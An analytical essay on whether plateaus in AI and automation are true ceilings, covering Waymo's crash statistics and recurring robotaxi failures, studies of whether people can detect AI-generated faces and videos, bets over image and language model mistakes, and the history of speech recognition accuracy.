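Suppose a fleet drives n miles and nobody dies. If the true death rate is r per mile, the chance of this is e^(−rn). To show with 95% confidence that the cars have a lower death rate than human drivers, this chance must be no more than 5% when r is the human rate, 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. Since e^(−3) is about 0.05, rn must be about 3, which requires about 275 million miles.

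A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 miles an hour would take about 12.5 years to cover 275 million miles. Smith (2018) quoted this calculation in *Autonomously Driven Car Kills Pedestrian*, sent to a mailing list of safety engineers four days after an Uber test car killed a woman in Arizona.

Even a fleet much safer than human drivers could fail the test. A fleet exactly as safe as human drivers would have a 5% chance of covering 275 million miles without a death. A fleet twice as safe would have a 22% chance, and one ten times as safe would fail about a quarter of the time. If one death occurs, the distance required rises to about 435 million miles. Measuring the death rate to within 20% requires data on about 96 deaths, or 8.8 billion miles of driving at the human rate.

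So for many years, a lack of proof that driverless cars kill fewer people will be only weak evidence that they don't. Injuries are easier to study because they are far more common. RAND counted 77 reported injuries per 100 million miles, and by the same formula, 3.9 million miles without an injury would be enough to show that driverless cars don't injure people more often than that.

Waymo's cars had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver by the end of June 2026, almost exactly RAND's figure. But those miles included fatal crashes. In one, in January 2025, a speeding driver in San Francisco hit a group of stopped vehicles, including an empty Waymo, and killed someone in another car. The Waymo was not at fault, but RAND's test counts fatal crashes regardless of fault. Waymo says it has not driven far enough to report a separate result for deaths.

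The calculation also assumes that the cars stay the same. In *How Safe Is Really "Safe Enough" for Autonomous Vehicles?*, Koopman points out that any change in equipment, software or territory can make past data a worse guide to future risk. By the time a company has driven enough miles to prove that its cars are safe, it will have replaced the software many times.

### The crash record in 2026

Waymo's analysis covers Phoenix, the San Francisco Bay Area, Los Angeles, Austin and Atlanta. Its cars were in 0.67 injury crashes per million miles, 82% fewer than the estimated 3.77 for human drivers. In total, they were in about 182 injury crashes, where human drivers would have had about 1,023. They were in about three crashes that seriously injured or killed someone, 95% fewer than the 58 human drivers would have had.

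The company starts with the crash reports it has to file with the federal government and counts crashes regardless of who caused them. For human drivers' crash rate, it uses police records and mileage from the same counties, giving more weight to the neighbourhoods where its cars drive most. It excludes freeway crashes and mileage from both rates.

Waymo also adjusts the injury-crash rate for human drivers upward, because by a federal estimate 32% of injury crashes are never reported to the police. Without this adjustment, Waymo's cars still had about 74% fewer injury crashes than human drivers, rather than 82% fewer. Waymo doesn't adjust the rate for crashes in which an airbag went off, and those were also 82% rarer.

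IIHS independently checked the safety record of Waymo's cars over about 50 million driverless miles from 2021 to 2024. Its researchers read the crash reports and judged which crashes an ordinary person would have reported to the police. Counting only those, Waymo's cars had 68% fewer crashes than human drivers and 81% fewer injury crashes. The advantage was smaller in San Francisco, at 35%, and in Austin the cars did 4% worse, though on few miles.

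The result depends on trusting the researchers' judgement about which crashes to count. The researchers removed about a quarter of the reports, then decided that only 22% of the remaining 736 crashes, which involved several companies, would have been reported to the police. That left 64 crashes of driverless Waymos. Hughes (2026), in *IIHS Claims Waymos Are Safer Than Human Drivers If You Squint*, mocked the exercise and complained that crash data is much harder to sort through for autonomous vehicles than for human drivers. IIHS largely agrees about the data. Its president said the current system can't support continuous monitoring of a large expansion. Only Waymo volunteers its driverless mileage, so nobody can calculate a crash rate for its competitors.

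Koopman has a different complaint. He thinks it is unfair to compare a new car full of safety features, driving in mild conditions, with a population that includes drunk drivers and 20-year-old cars. Waymo replies that it wants to know how its cars change the current level of danger, which includes the danger from drunk drivers. It also cites an insurance study of 25 million miles in which its cars had 90% fewer injury claims than human-driven cars of recent model years. That study addresses the objection about old cars, but it doesn't show how Waymo would compare with a sober, attentive driver. Nobody knows how many miles such drivers cover, so their crash rate can't be calculated.

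The injury figure has also stopped improving. It was 82% in Waymo's reports on 170 million miles, 220 million (Waymo, 2026) and 271 million. Someone might cite this plateau as evidence of a ceiling. One explanation is that each figure averages over all the miles since the service began, so recent changes barely affect it. Another may lie in the kinds of injury crash that remain.

| Type of injury crash | Expected with human drivers | Waymo | Reduction |
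|---|---|---|---|
| Vehicles meeting at an intersection | 404 | 15 | 96% |
| Single vehicle | 72 | 2 | 97% |
| Pedestrian | 93 | 7 | 93% |
| Cyclist | 65 | 9 | 86% |
| Vehicles side by side | 68 | 12 | 82% |
| One vehicle into the back of another | 169 | 88 | 48% |

Nearly half of Waymo's remaining injury crashes are rear-end collisions. Even a car that never made a mistake would sometimes be hit from behind, so as long as people drive most of the other cars, better software can't bring this crash rate to zero. We can't tell how low the rate could go, because the figures don't separate crashes in which the Waymo hit another vehicle from those in which it was hit. The types of crash in which a driver's own errors matter most, such as single-vehicle crashes, have almost disappeared.

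### Failures that came back

An average over 271 million miles can look excellent while the cars keep getting particular situations wrong. By late 2025, Austin's school district had reported 19 cases of Waymo cars illegally passing stopped school buses since the start of the school year, including some after a software update meant to prevent it. Waymo issued a recall in December. The district also tried to help Waymo train its cars, but the attempt didn't work, according to a March 2026 Wired report cited in Koopman's *Edge Cases and the Long Tail of Safety*.

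Waymo also had repeated problems with closed freeway lanes. ABC7's *Waymo recalls thousands of robotaxis due to software glitch* (2026) reports that the June 2026 recall Sullivan discussed followed incidents in San Francisco and Phoenix. Waymo paused its freeway rides in California and later resumed them. Rivers reported eight more incidents in closed lanes between 1 October and 6 November, and three more on 9 November.

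Two of the November cases led to a ban. On 5 November three driverless Waymos entered a construction zone, and the next day one tried to get past highway patrol cars that were holding back traffic in San Francisco. On 11 November California's Department of Motor Vehicles barred Waymo's driverless cars from the state's freeways, calling the cars "an imminent hazard to public safety". According to ABC News' *Waymo suspends all driverless taxi rides on freeways after ban in California* (2026), Waymo stopped freeway rides everywhere else the same day.

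About ten days later, Waymo issued two recalls of its entire fleet, one because cars had entered closed freeway lanes and the other because they had failed to stay stopped when police gave hand signals. Rivers wrote on 30 November that Waymo had fixed one problem with new software before filing the recall papers but was still working on a remedy for the other. For now, Waymo is keeping its cars off freeways to prevent them from entering closed lanes. It says that nobody was hurt in the closed-lane incidents and that the cars hit nothing.

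School buses and roadworks are ordinary, but the cars repeatedly got them wrong. These failures don't fit the usual picture of edge cases. Sullivan worried that people will never stop producing weird conditions, and Koopman's second imaginary fleet kept meeting surprises that were nearly all new. Koopman now counts as an edge case anything missing or scarce in a system's training data, however common it is on the road. Some cases consist entirely of familiar things in an unfamiliar combination, like the worker with a stop sign in Marcus's example.

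Repeated failures give engineers a known problem to work on, but the cars failed again after engineers had worked on it. Koopman speculates that the cause is end-to-end learning, in which a single trained system handles everything from sensor data to driving decisions. He says this approach produces sophisticated behaviour with less engineering, but once such a system has learned something bad, it may be hard to find the training data that will correct it.

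The record is still weak evidence for a ceiling. Less than five months passed between the June recall and the ban, and Waymo publishes no freeway crash rate because it has driven too few miles on freeways. So nobody outside the company can say whether its cars were entering closed lanes more or less often per mile.

Repeated failures can still limit what the company may do, even if the average crash rate stays low. Koopman imagines that all cars become driverless and US road deaths fall from 40,000 a year to 10,000, but every victim is a child hit in a marked school crossing by a speeding car that ran a red light. He doubts the public would accept this trade. He calls such patterns "risk hot spots" and argues that a car must meet several separate requirements, so doing very well on one cannot make up for failing another. California's regulators acted similarly when they barred Waymo from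 the state's freeways over a danger to construction workers, before any worker had been hurt.

### The people who help the cars

A driving system doesn't have to handle every situation on its own if it can detect when it needs help and get it. Waymo's cars can contact a human agent for more information in difficult or unusual situations, which the company calls remote assistance. Waymo says remote assistance has been part of the design from the beginning and is one reason its ride service could grow safely.

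Koopman's 2026 essay on edge cases treats these assistants as central to the problem. The industry first planned to collect enough data to cover every case. After spending tens of billions of dollars, he writes, companies have found that there are too many. He thinks a system that has learned enough cases to drive alone, at a risk people would accept, is "easily a decade away" and may be impossible. But he also thinks the companies have a workable substitute, in which the computer does most of the driving and people supply common sense when the computer lacks it.

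His pessimism is therefore about one method, training on every case. For the service as a whole, he says, four things have to go right:

- The car has to recognise that it needs help. Machine learning tends to be overconfident in just the situations it has not learned, and Koopman considers this far from solved.
- The assistant has to understand the scene, which may depend on something that happened earlier, such as a "road closed" sign a quarter of a mile back.
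- The assistant needs enough time and enough control over the car to do something about it.
- The assistant has to be right, because a car that has asked whether a light is red has no good way to check the answer.

A car that drives confidently into a closed lane has probably failed on the first of these. In San Francisco on 20 December 2025, the problem was too many requests for human confirmation. A fire at an electrical substation cut power to about 130,000 customers and put traffic lights out across the city. Waymo's cars treat a dark signal as a four-way stop but sometimes request confirmation from a person. The company said afterwards that its cars had crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day, but so many sent requests at once that a backlog built up. Cars waited in the road, some of them blocking intersections, and Waymo suspended the service.

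In a hypothetical fleet of 1,000 cars that each need one minute of help per hour, about 17 assistants are busy at any moment. If a power cut makes every car need that minute every five minutes instead, the fleet needs 200 assistants. Such an event would barely change the number of crashes per mile, and calculations that treat rare surprises as independent, like Koopman's for his two fleets, leave it out. He now urges companies to plan ahead for hurricanes and earthquakes.

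Edge cases also cost money, because companies pay remote assistants to help cars through them. If each car needs help at a constant rate, the company must hire assistants as fast as it adds cars, and the service may never become cheap. If cars need help less often with each year of training, one assistant can look after more of them, so progress on edge cases would lower the wage bill per car. Koopman regards the number of assistants as one of the two big open questions, along with whether companies can make the cars safe enough.

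Critics disagree with Waymo about whether to call its cars autonomous. Waymo says that an outside audit found them autonomous by the industry's standards. Koopman calls today's robotaxis a hybrid of computer and human driver. Karpathy told Patel that companies had in a sense moved the person out of passengers' sight. Whichever name is used, the crash rate measures how the cars and their assistants perform together. It doesn't prove that a machine can handle rare situations by itself, because the published figures don't show how many crashes the assistants prevented.

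### Where the cars can drive

A company can keep its crash rate low by keeping its cars off the roads that are hardest for them. This is the best reason for caution about Waymo's 82% figure, which compares human and robot drivers only on surface streets in five areas, none of which gets much snow. Analysts have also pointed out that the cars drive only on urban roads the company has mapped in advance (Quartz, 2026). IIHS classes the cars as Level 4, meaning they need no human supervision under certain conditions. A Level 5 car, which could drive in all conditions, does not yet exist.

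Within those limits, Waymo's service has expanded quickly. It reached 14 cities in September 2026 with new services in Denver, San Diego and Tampa (Compton, 2026, *Waymo expands driverless robotaxi service to 3 major US cities*). In late October, the company was adding nearly 250 square miles of coverage in five metropolitan areas (Lambert, 2026, *Waymo adds nearly 250 square miles of robotaxi coverage in 5 cities*). The injury reduction held at 82% during much of this growth, but the analysis does not yet include the newest cities.

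Two weeks after that expansion, Waymo paused its freeway rides everywhere. It had offered them in only five of what it counts as 13 operating areas, according to *Waymo pauses all US freeway operations of its self-driving cars* (Aguilar Prieto, 2026). *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents* (Potter) reports that this was the second time in 2026 that safety problems had stopped its freeway rides in California. The published crash rate has never included freeways, so it will not reflect this setback.

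Waymo is still testing on freeways with trained specialists behind the wheel. California says it will lift the ban once the company shows it has fixed the faults. If the cars learn to handle closed lanes, this flaw will have delayed freeway service by months or perhaps a few years. If Waymo has to keep the cars off any freeway with roadworks, they could continue to crash far less often than human drivers but be unable to make many of the trips people drive every day.

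## Artificial faces, pictures and lists of chatbot mistakes

A flaw in a digital face or a generated picture matters because people notice it, so measurements of it depend on who is looking, for how long, and what they can compare it with. A self-driving car's failures, by contrast, appear in crash reports.

### What Mori's curve claims

Masahiro Mori's *The Uncanny Valley* (2012) is the authorised English translation of his 1970 essay. Mori, then a robotics professor at the Tokyo Institute of Technology, expected people to warm to robots as they became more humanlike. But when a robot looked almost alive, empathy would abruptly turn to revulsion. A summary by the Control Systems Technology Group, also called *The Uncanny Valley*, compares this to climbing a mountain with a valley just before the summit. Empathy rises again beyond the valley.

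Mori's idea concerned people's reactions, as Kageki (2012) explains in *An Uncanny Mind*. The curve plots those reactions against likeness to a human and does not predict how lifelike engineers can make a robot. But its descent into the valley is easy to mistake for a ceiling, because each technical improvement there makes people like the result less. A studio that judged its progress by audience reactions at that stage would think it was getting worse.

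In 2012 Mori said he had no motivation to build a robot on the far side of the uncanny valley, and he praised Honda's Asimo, which is appealing but doesn't look human. Robot makers can avoid a human likeness, but a film-maker who needs a human character has less choice.

### Digital actors

*Final Fantasy: The Spirits Within*, released in July 2001, was the first photorealistic computer-animated feature film. Its makers hoped to cast the heroine, Aki Ross, as an artificial actress in later films. The film cost $137 million and earned $85.1 million at the box office, though films lose money for many reasons.

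Everything Is Remix's *Beyond Uncanny Valley* describes Holly, a girl in *The Polar Express* (2004), as "strange and ghost-like", and says the digital Luke Skywalker in *The Mandalorian* 16 years later didn't look much better. It argues that computer graphics never produced a truly believable human in at least forty years, and that the apes in *Kingdom of the Planet of the Apes* were convincing because they weren't people.

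The evidence doesn't support that "never". Viewers complain only about the digital humans they recognize as digital, so a list of failures would leave out any that fooled everyone.

For most of those years, artists and programmers specified a face's shape, skin and movements by hand, and any detail they overlooked was missing from the result. Newer systems learn such details from large collections of photographs. In a generative adversarial network, or GAN, one network makes images while another learns to distinguish them from real ones, and each improves by competing with the other. A diffusion model learns to turn random noise into a picture by removing the noise in steps. Everything Is a Remix credits AI with crossing the uncanny valley, which computer graphics had failed to do, though it found that generated video bloggers stopped being convincing when watched for long enough. If modelling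 faces by hand had a ceiling, it applied only to that method.

### Can people tell generated faces from photographs?

In 2022 Sophie Nightingale and Hany Farid tested people on faces generated by a GAN called StyleGAN2. *AI-generated images of familiar faces are indistinguishable from real photographs* (Kramer, Jones and colleagues, 2025) cites this as one of several studies in which viewers couldn't tell such faces from real ones. The people in those images didn't exist, so viewers didn't know how they should look. Kramer and colleagues wanted to know whether people would do better with faces they knew.

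The researchers first used ChatGPT to make a fictional counterpart for each of 96 photographs of real people, with a similar background, lighting, gender and ethnicity. The 110 participants correctly judged whether a face was real or generated only 43% of the time, which is worse than guessing. The researchers estimated that participants recognised 20% of the generated faces as generated and mistook 38% of the real photographs for generated ones.

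A second group of 115 people judged pictures of 100 celebrities and got 52% right. Knowing a face well helped them recognize real photographs but not spot generated ones. In a third experiment, 127 people saw each picture between two photographs labelled as real, and the share of generated pictures they caught rose from 32% to 56%. So despite the paper's title, people could sometimes tell the difference when they had labelled real photographs for comparison. When another 120 people saw three pictures without labels, they found the generated one in a third of the sets that contained one.

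The researchers adjusted the colour, brightness and blur of the generated pictures to match the photographs, and they replaced celebrities whom ChatGPT refused to draw.

Nightingale also worked on a later study that reached a different result, Ivory, McGettigan and colleagues' *Human detection of AI-generated faces and voices is not domain-general* (2026). In it, 172 young adults saw 20 photographs and 20 faces generated by Adobe Firefly, a diffusion model, for 2.75 seconds each. They judged 65% correctly, calling 74% of the photographs and 43% of the Firefly faces real. They judged 54% of voices correctly, which fits the finding in Lavan, Irvine and colleagues' *Voice clones sound realistic but not (yet) hyperrealistic* (2025) that cloned voices can sound as real as recordings.

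Ivory and colleagues point out that the earlier studies used GANs. The type of generator can't be the whole explanation, because Kramer and colleagues also describe ChatGPT's image generator as a diffusion model, and their viewers did worse than chance. Another difference is that Ivory and colleagues first showed people labelled examples of both kinds and let them practise with feedback. People who said they relied on smooth skin also did better, so it may have given these particular faces away. A newer kind of generator can have a more visible flaw than an older one, so such a flaw is weak evidence of where the field is heading.

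### Can people tell generated videos from real ones?

In *DF26*, Shykula, Yermakov and colleagues (2026) tested whether people could spot generated videos of a single person speaking, made by seven recent generators. An estimated 118 people, mostly students at technical universities, watched five-second clips without sound. They correctly identified 52.6% of the generated clips.

Viewers called 24% of the real clips fake, so if the generated clips had looked perfectly real, viewers should have called about 24% of those fake too. They called more than twice that share fake. The researchers call this near chance, and the paper's full title says that we can't tell fake from real anymore, but they are comparing the result with 50% instead of 24%.

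The same correction makes the other studies easier to compare. In this table, a difference of zero means viewers could not tell generated items from real ones, and a negative difference means the generated ones looked more real.

| Study | Generated items called fake | Real items called fake | Difference (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kramer: invented faces | 20% | 38% | −18 |
| Kramer: celebrities | 32% | 30% | +2 |
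| Kramer: celebrities beside labelled photographs | 56% | 38% | +18 |
| Sarfraz: videos of varied scenes | 57% | 36% | +21 |
| Shykula: videos of people speaking | 53% | 24% | +29 |
| Ivory: faces | 57% | 26% | +31 |

The fourth row comes from *Synthetic Realities*, in which Sarfraz, Karim and Kim (2025) showed 87 people 18 real and 18 generated clips of historical, film-like and natural scenes. Viewers recognized 79% of the generated clips that began from a still image, 49% of those that extended the edges of a real video, and 43% of those made from a written description. The study used only six generated clips of each kind. The techniques also used different models, so the study can't separate the effect of the technique from that of the model.

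Clips that began from a still image were the easiest to catch in that study, but among the hardest in DF26, where viewers caught between 25% and 46% of them, depending on the generator. Viewers did worst on a model called LTX 2.3, catching 25.2% of its clips. They called real clips fake at almost exactly the same rate, so they effectively couldn't see the model's flaws in five-second silent clips. *Synthetic Realities* included an older LTX model. The difference between the studies might reflect rapid improvement, but they showed such different scenes that it's hard to be sure.

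People can find a video attractive even if it doesn't look like an ordinary recording. Artificial Analysis, a benchmarking firm, scores video generators by people's preferences. Of the seven generators in DF26, Grok Imagine 1.0 had the highest score, but viewers also caught the largest share of its clips, 76.5%.

These conflicts mean that no single number describes how realistic AI faces or videos are, so a disappointing result from one study can't show that progress has a ceiling. The best evidence of change comes from DF26, because the same people also judged clips from two older collections. They caught 74.5% and 69.8% of the older fakes, compared with 52.6% of the new ones, and did about equally well on real videos across the collections. The comparison is imperfect because many of the older fakes altered an existing face rather than creating the whole scene.

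Some flaws remain detectable after people stop seeing them. Shykula and colleagues retrained a detection program on clips from one freely available generator, then tested it on four commercial ones. For three of the four, it rated a random generated clip as more suspicious than a random real one at least 93% of the time. Such flaws matter to someone checking evidence, but not to a film audience. However, a film audience watches for much longer than five seconds, and with sound, so the experiments don't show that a generated actor could convince an audience for a whole film.

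### Alexander's bet on pictures

Critics of image generators also pointed to particular mistakes. The best known was probably hands with too many fingers, but people mostly judged that flaw by impression, so it is hard to say how quickly it became rarer. Mistakes in combining objects are better documented because Scott Alexander made a bet about them.

In June 2022, OpenAI's image generator DALL-E 2 could draw an astronaut, a fox and lipstick, but was likely to put the lipstick on the astronaut when the prompt described a fox wearing it. Alexander expected a few months of research to fix such errors. A reader called Vitor replied that a real solution seemed "AI-complete", meaning as hard as building a full artificial mind. Astral Codex Ten's *Now I Really Won That AI Bet* gives the terms of their bet. On 1 June 2025, the best available model would make ten pictures for each of five prompts,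 such as "a child riding a llama with a bell on its tail through a desert". Alexander would win $100 if, for at least three prompts, one of the ten pictures was right in every detail.

| Date | Model | Prompts passed | Who judged |
|---|---|---|---|
| June 2022 | DALL-E 2 | 0 of 5 | Alexander |
| September 2022 | Google Imagen | 1 of 5 | Surge AI |
| January 2024 | DALL-E 3 | 2 of 5 | Surge AI |
| December 2024 | Google Imagen 3 | 3 of 5 | Alexander |
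| June 2025 | GPT-4o | 5 of 5 | Alexander; the agreed judge, Gwern, confirmed the win |

Alexander was right that image models would improve but too optimistic about how fast. He declared victory in September 2022, in a post called *I Won My Three Year AI Progress Bet In Three Months*, after giving Imagen three passes. The data-labelling company Surge AI gave it only one, and he withdrew the claim. Forecasters on Metaculus were overconfident too. In *AI image model bet in 2023* (2022), they gave a 90% chance that a model would win the bet during 2023, and none did. For two and a half years, someone could have cited the llama's missing bell as a persistent flaw.

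The terms were lenient enough that Alexander could have won with a model that was usually wrong. A model that gets each picture right only 10% of the time would have a 65% chance of at least one success in ten attempts at a prompt, and therefore a 77% chance of passing at least three of the five prompts.

GPT-4o got all five prompts right on the first try, which was much better than the terms required. A model that succeeded 55% of the time would still do that in about one test in 20. Five successes are therefore good evidence that a model usually handles prompts like these, but weak evidence that it almost always does. GPT-4o then failed a harder prompt from Alexander, with a fox, lipstick, a basketball, a newspaper headline, and a raven holding a key.

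### Marcus's prompts and their retests

Language models have had a similar history. In January 2020 Marcus listed simple failures of GPT-2 in The Gradient's *GPT-2 and the Nature of Intelligence*. For example, when asked to complete a sentence about putting two trophies on a table and then adding another, the model gave the total as five. Marcus and Davis (2020) did the same for GPT-3 in *GPT-3, Bloviator*. In one example, GPT-3 was given a story about somebody drinking cranberry juice with a little grape juice in it, and continued it with "You are now dead."

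Alexander tried 15 of these prompts on an improved GPT-3 in 2022. Astral Codex Ten's *My Bet* counts between five and seven successes on the nine prompts that GPT-2 had failed, and 4.5 on the six that GPT-3 had failed. In 2023, GPT-4 answered all 15 correctly, according to the post *GPT-4 solves Gary Marcus induced flubs*.

In *What does it mean when an AI fails?*, Marcus quotes Davis as saying that Alexander's first retest used only prompts the old model had got wrong, so Alexander "couldn't detect backsliding". When Davis ran the full set of questions from the article he wrote with Marcus, he found a more modest improvement, with some answers now correct and others worse.

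Retesting only failures also makes luck look like progress. These models generate text partly at random, so the same prompt can succeed once and fail the next time. If a model answers every prompt correctly half the time, it will get about half of its earlier failures right on a retest without having changed. Luck could therefore explain much of the 2022 result, but not GPT-4's, because a model that was right half the time would answer all 15 prompts correctly only about once in 33,000 tests.

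GPT-4 may also have succeeded because the prompts had been public for years and could have been in its training data. One reader reworded a couple of them, and GPT-4 did just as well. Another noted that the published articles contained the wrong answers, so training on them alone should not have taught a model the right ones, though OpenAI could have added corrected examples on purpose.

Critics then turned to mistakes about letters. Marcus posted GPT-4's wrong answers to questions about the third word or letter of a sentence, and readers of the same post suggested a cause. The model receives text as tokens, chunks that often contain several letters, so it has no direct access to the spelling. One reader reported that it could correctly give the third digit of the third three-digit prime number, which suggests that it had trouble reading letters, not counting to three. If so, the flaw was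 built in, but only to one way of feeding text to a model, and a system that read single characters would probably avoid it.

### Does fixing the examples fix the weakness?

Marcus accepts that Alexander won his bet but denies that the win shows much. In *Scott Alexander's Misleading Victory Lap*, he argues that a developer can add training examples for any known problem, and that this "doesn't mean you have a general solution". He asked GPT-4o to draw five characters on a stage, including a one-armed person, a five-legged dog and a bear with three heads, and it failed in all four attempts.

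His objection is logically correct, because success on five public prompts cannot prove a general skill. But his own tests give mixed support to the idea that companies patch the famous examples. In 2022 he made "horse rides astronaut" notorious as a prompt that Imagen got backwards. Three years later, in *Image generation*, he tried it four times on Imagen 4, which failed every time, so Google had apparently not patched even that example. OpenAI's o3 fits his suspicion better, because it handled some of his old examples but failed on a new one, a woman writing with her left hand and wearing a watch on her right.

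He also found that Imagen 4 was far better at lettering, once a standard way to spot a generated picture, though it still labelled the parts of a bicycle with nonsense. In April 2026 Willison (2026) posted a picture from ChatGPT Images 2.0 in which a horse rides an astronaut, who rides a pelican, which rides a bicycle. Without being asked, the model added a road sign that reads "WHY ARE YOU LIKE THIS". The astronaut's toes were wrong, and one picture doesn't show how often the model succeeds. Two months earlier, the International AI Safety Report by Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) had said that leading systems make photorealistic images but still struggle to count the objects in an image.

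Alexander and Marcus disagree less about the examples than their posts suggest. In 2022 Marcus offered to bet that he and Davis could find many reasoning failures in GPT-4 within a day. Alexander declined in Astral Codex Ten's *Somewhat Contra Marcus On AI Scaling*, because he also expected them to succeed. He claimed only that the next update would fix certain minor problems. Alexander and Marcus dispute whether new failures reveal a missing ability, such as a model of how the world works, or only a skill that is still improving.

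Critics could keep finding new failures whether or not AI progress has a ceiling. Suppose an image model gets each detail of a prompt right 95% of the time, independently of the others. It will fail on about half of all prompts with 14 details. If it improves to 99%, it will make a fifth as many mistakes on the same number of details, but a critic can still make it fail about half the time by asking for 69 details.

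A better test would use new prompts for each model, with their kind and length set in advance, and count successes as well as failures. If models really lacked an ability, their failure rate should stay high on new prompts even as failures on the old ones were fixed. One reader of the GPT-4 post similarly argued that if some class of problems will stay hard, somebody should be able to build a benchmark on which models keep struggling.

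Marcus has proposed a rougher measure, the effort needed to find a mistake. He expects mistakes to become much harder to find once AGI arrives, and he predicted in 2025 that clear failures at combining parts into wholes would still be easy to find at the end of 2027. He found half a dozen in GPT-4o in less than an hour.

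## Plateaus that ended in speech recognition and translation

Speech recognition and machine translation each went through a long plateau that knowledgeable people took for a ceiling. Their mistake is easier to see if we distinguish a method's ceiling, the best result that one way of building a system can reach, from a task's ceiling, the best result that any system could reach from the same input. If a person can transcribe a recording that a machine can't, the machine hasn't reached the task's ceiling, though it may have reached its method's.

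### Fortner's obituary for speech recognition

Fortner (2010) declared speech recognition dead in *Rest in Peas*, a widely discussed essay published that May. Fortner wrote that its accuracy had "flat-lined in 2001" at 80%, while people reached as much as 98%. By those figures, machines made up to ten times as many errors as people.

Fortner thought the gap would persist. He wrote that the core design of speech recognisers dated from the 1950s and 1960s, and that progress since then had come mainly from faster computers and more digital text. Recognisers used the text to learn which words usually go together, so they could choose "serve as the inspiration" over the similar-sounding "serve as the installation". The supply of text grew from about a million words in the 1980s to a trillion in 2006, but after 2001 neither more data nor more computing power made any difference.

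His explanation was that language has too many possible sentences to cover, 10^570 by one estimate, so a recogniser keeps encountering new ones and has to guess. A few key words often carry a sentence's meaning, and a recogniser that chooses likely words tends to replace them with more common ones that sound similar.

People get around this by knowing what words mean, and Fortner argued that efforts to give computers such knowledge had failed too. Programs that analysed grammar were right about 80% of the time on unrestricted text. Microsoft had shelved MindNet, which tried to work out the meanings of words from dictionaries. He concluded that the approach of the previous two decades had "hit a dead end" and that the alternative was to build artificial intelligence first. Since many people had expected speech recognition to lead to AI, he took the failure of one method of speech recognition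 as a sign that AI itself might not be coming.

The programmer Jeff Atwood repeated the 80% figure in his Coding Horror post *Whatever Happened to Voice Recognition?* and added that when he said "balloon boy" to his iPhone, it searched for "blue boy". The post also contained evidence against a plateau. In 2004, Mike Bliss read a poem to his computer, which garbled much of it. He tried again in 2008, and after five minutes of training on his voice, the software got all but two words right.

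### What critics said at the time

Jeff Foley of Nuance, which made the dictation program Dragon NaturallySpeaking, objected that an accuracy figure means nothing until somebody defines the task. He said that dictation by one person into a close microphone was already far more than 80% accurate, and that transcribing a conversation between several people was a different and harder task. *Rest in Peas*, a forum post about the essay, quotes his reply at length (kmaclean, 2010).

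Pieraccini, who later described how speech specialists had repeated the same forecast for decades, made a similar point in the Speech Technology article *Why We Don't Have HAL 9000...Yet*. He also disputed the claim about funding. The Pentagon's research agency had cut some speech projects in 2001, but after the attacks of 11 September it started a large one to interpret speech and text in several languages. Pieraccini expected that "some smart kid from a university" would eventually find a better method.

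Others criticized the graph Fortner used. In the comments on EconLog in 2010, Mark Bahner pointed out that Fortner had picked one of the chart's many curves, and that it ended in 2002. Another curve for conversational speech ran to 2004 and showed continued improvement. Fortner had written that the US standards institute, NIST, last tested conversational speech in 2002, but NIST's *Rich Transcription Evaluation* lists a test of telephone conversations in October 2004 and tests of meetings until 2009.

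The 80% figure was roughly right for one task, transcribing telephone calls between strangers. Professional transcribers have an error rate of about 5% or 6% on such calls, so the 98% figure was not a fair comparison. On the same test, machines made three to four times as many errors as people, not ten times as many.

### Errors before and after neural networks

Researchers measure speech recognition by the word error rate, which is the number of wrong, missing and added words divided by the number of words spoken. The best-known recordings come from Switchboard, a collection of American telephone calls in which strangers discuss a set topic. *The IBM 2015 English Conversational Telephone Speech Recognition System* (Saon, Kuo and colleagues, 2015) collected the earlier results in this table. The figures are for the Switchboard part of "Hub5 2000", a government test from 2000.

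| Year | System | Test | Word error rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1995 | Early statistical recogniser | Switchboard | 43% |
| 2000 | Cambridge University | Hub5 2000 | 19.3% |
| 2004 | IBM, before deep networks | Rich Transcription 2004 | 15.2% |
| 2015 | IBM, deep networks | Hub5 2000 | 8.0% |
| 2016 | Microsoft | Hub5 2000 | 5.8% |
| March 2017 | IBM | Hub5 2000 | 5.5% |
| August 2017 | Microsoft | Hub5 2000 | 5.1% |

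The fall from 19.3% to 15.2% came after 2000, and the real improvement was probably larger, because the 2004 test seems to have been harder. One of IBM's later models had an error rate of 10.1% on it and only 7.2% on the 2000 test. So accuracy kept rising for at least three years after Fortner's flat line began.

The old method cut speech into slices of 25 milliseconds and used combinations of bell curves, known as Gaussian mixtures, to judge which sound each slice belonged to. A year after Fortner's essay, Seide, Li and Yu gave that job to a deep neural network in *Conversational Speech Transcription Using Context-Dependent Deep Neural Networks* (2011) and kept much of the rest of the design. On a test of telephone calls from 2003, errors fell from 27.4% to 18.5%.

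IBM's experience suggests why the older systems had stopped benefiting from scale. With those systems, its engineers had found no gain from dividing speech into more than about 10,000 categories of sound. They suspected that each category needed its own data and that there was too little to go around. A neural network shares most of what it learns across categories, and it still improved slightly when they went from 16,000 to 32,000. Training larger models on more data was the first part of IBM's method for reaching 8.0%.

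Fortner's argument can now be checked one step at a time:

1. *Accuracy had stopped improving in 2001.* This was wrong by at least three years, though a plateau followed.
2. *More data and computing power no longer helped.* This was roughly true of the old method, but it stopped being true once the sound model changed.
3. *Sound and statistics therefore weren't enough, and a machine would have to understand language first.* This was the assumption that failed. Recognisers improved by learning better statistics from sound and text, and nobody had to build a separate system for meaning beforehand.

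The new networks may have learned some of the understanding that Fortner thought was missing, as a defender of his could say, but they learned it from the kind of data he had declared exhausted.

### The dispute over human parity

In 2015, IBM's researchers expected machines to match people on Switchboard "within the next decade". Microsoft announced 17 months later that its system had done so. In *Achieving Human Parity in Conversational Speech Recognition*, Xiong, Droppo and colleagues (2016) reported error rates of 5.8% for the system and 5.9% for professional transcribers. On CallHome, a harder set of calls between friends and relatives, the rates were 11.0% and 11.3%.

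The human error rate had been uncertain until then. Researchers usually cited 4%, but that figure came from a "personal communication" that nobody could trace. Microsoft added the test recordings to the batch that a transcription company did for it every week, without saying why. One person transcribed each call and a second corrected the transcript, so 5.9% is the error rate of professionals doing routine work.

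*English Conversational Telephone Speech Recognition by Humans and Machines* (Saon, Kurata and colleagues, 2017) reports IBM's test of how well people could transcribe speech if they tried harder. Three transcribers listened to the recordings three or four times, and a senior colleague checked their work. The best of them had an error rate of 5.1% on Switchboard and 6.8% on CallHome. IBM's own system, then the most accurate, had error rates of 5.5% and 10.3%. Even the weakest transcriber had an error rate of only 7.8% on CallHome, where the researchers called parity "a distant dream".

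They had also found that 36 of the 40 speakers in the Switchboard test appeared in the training data. The CallHome result is therefore the better guide to how well the systems recognized speech from people who weren't in their training data.

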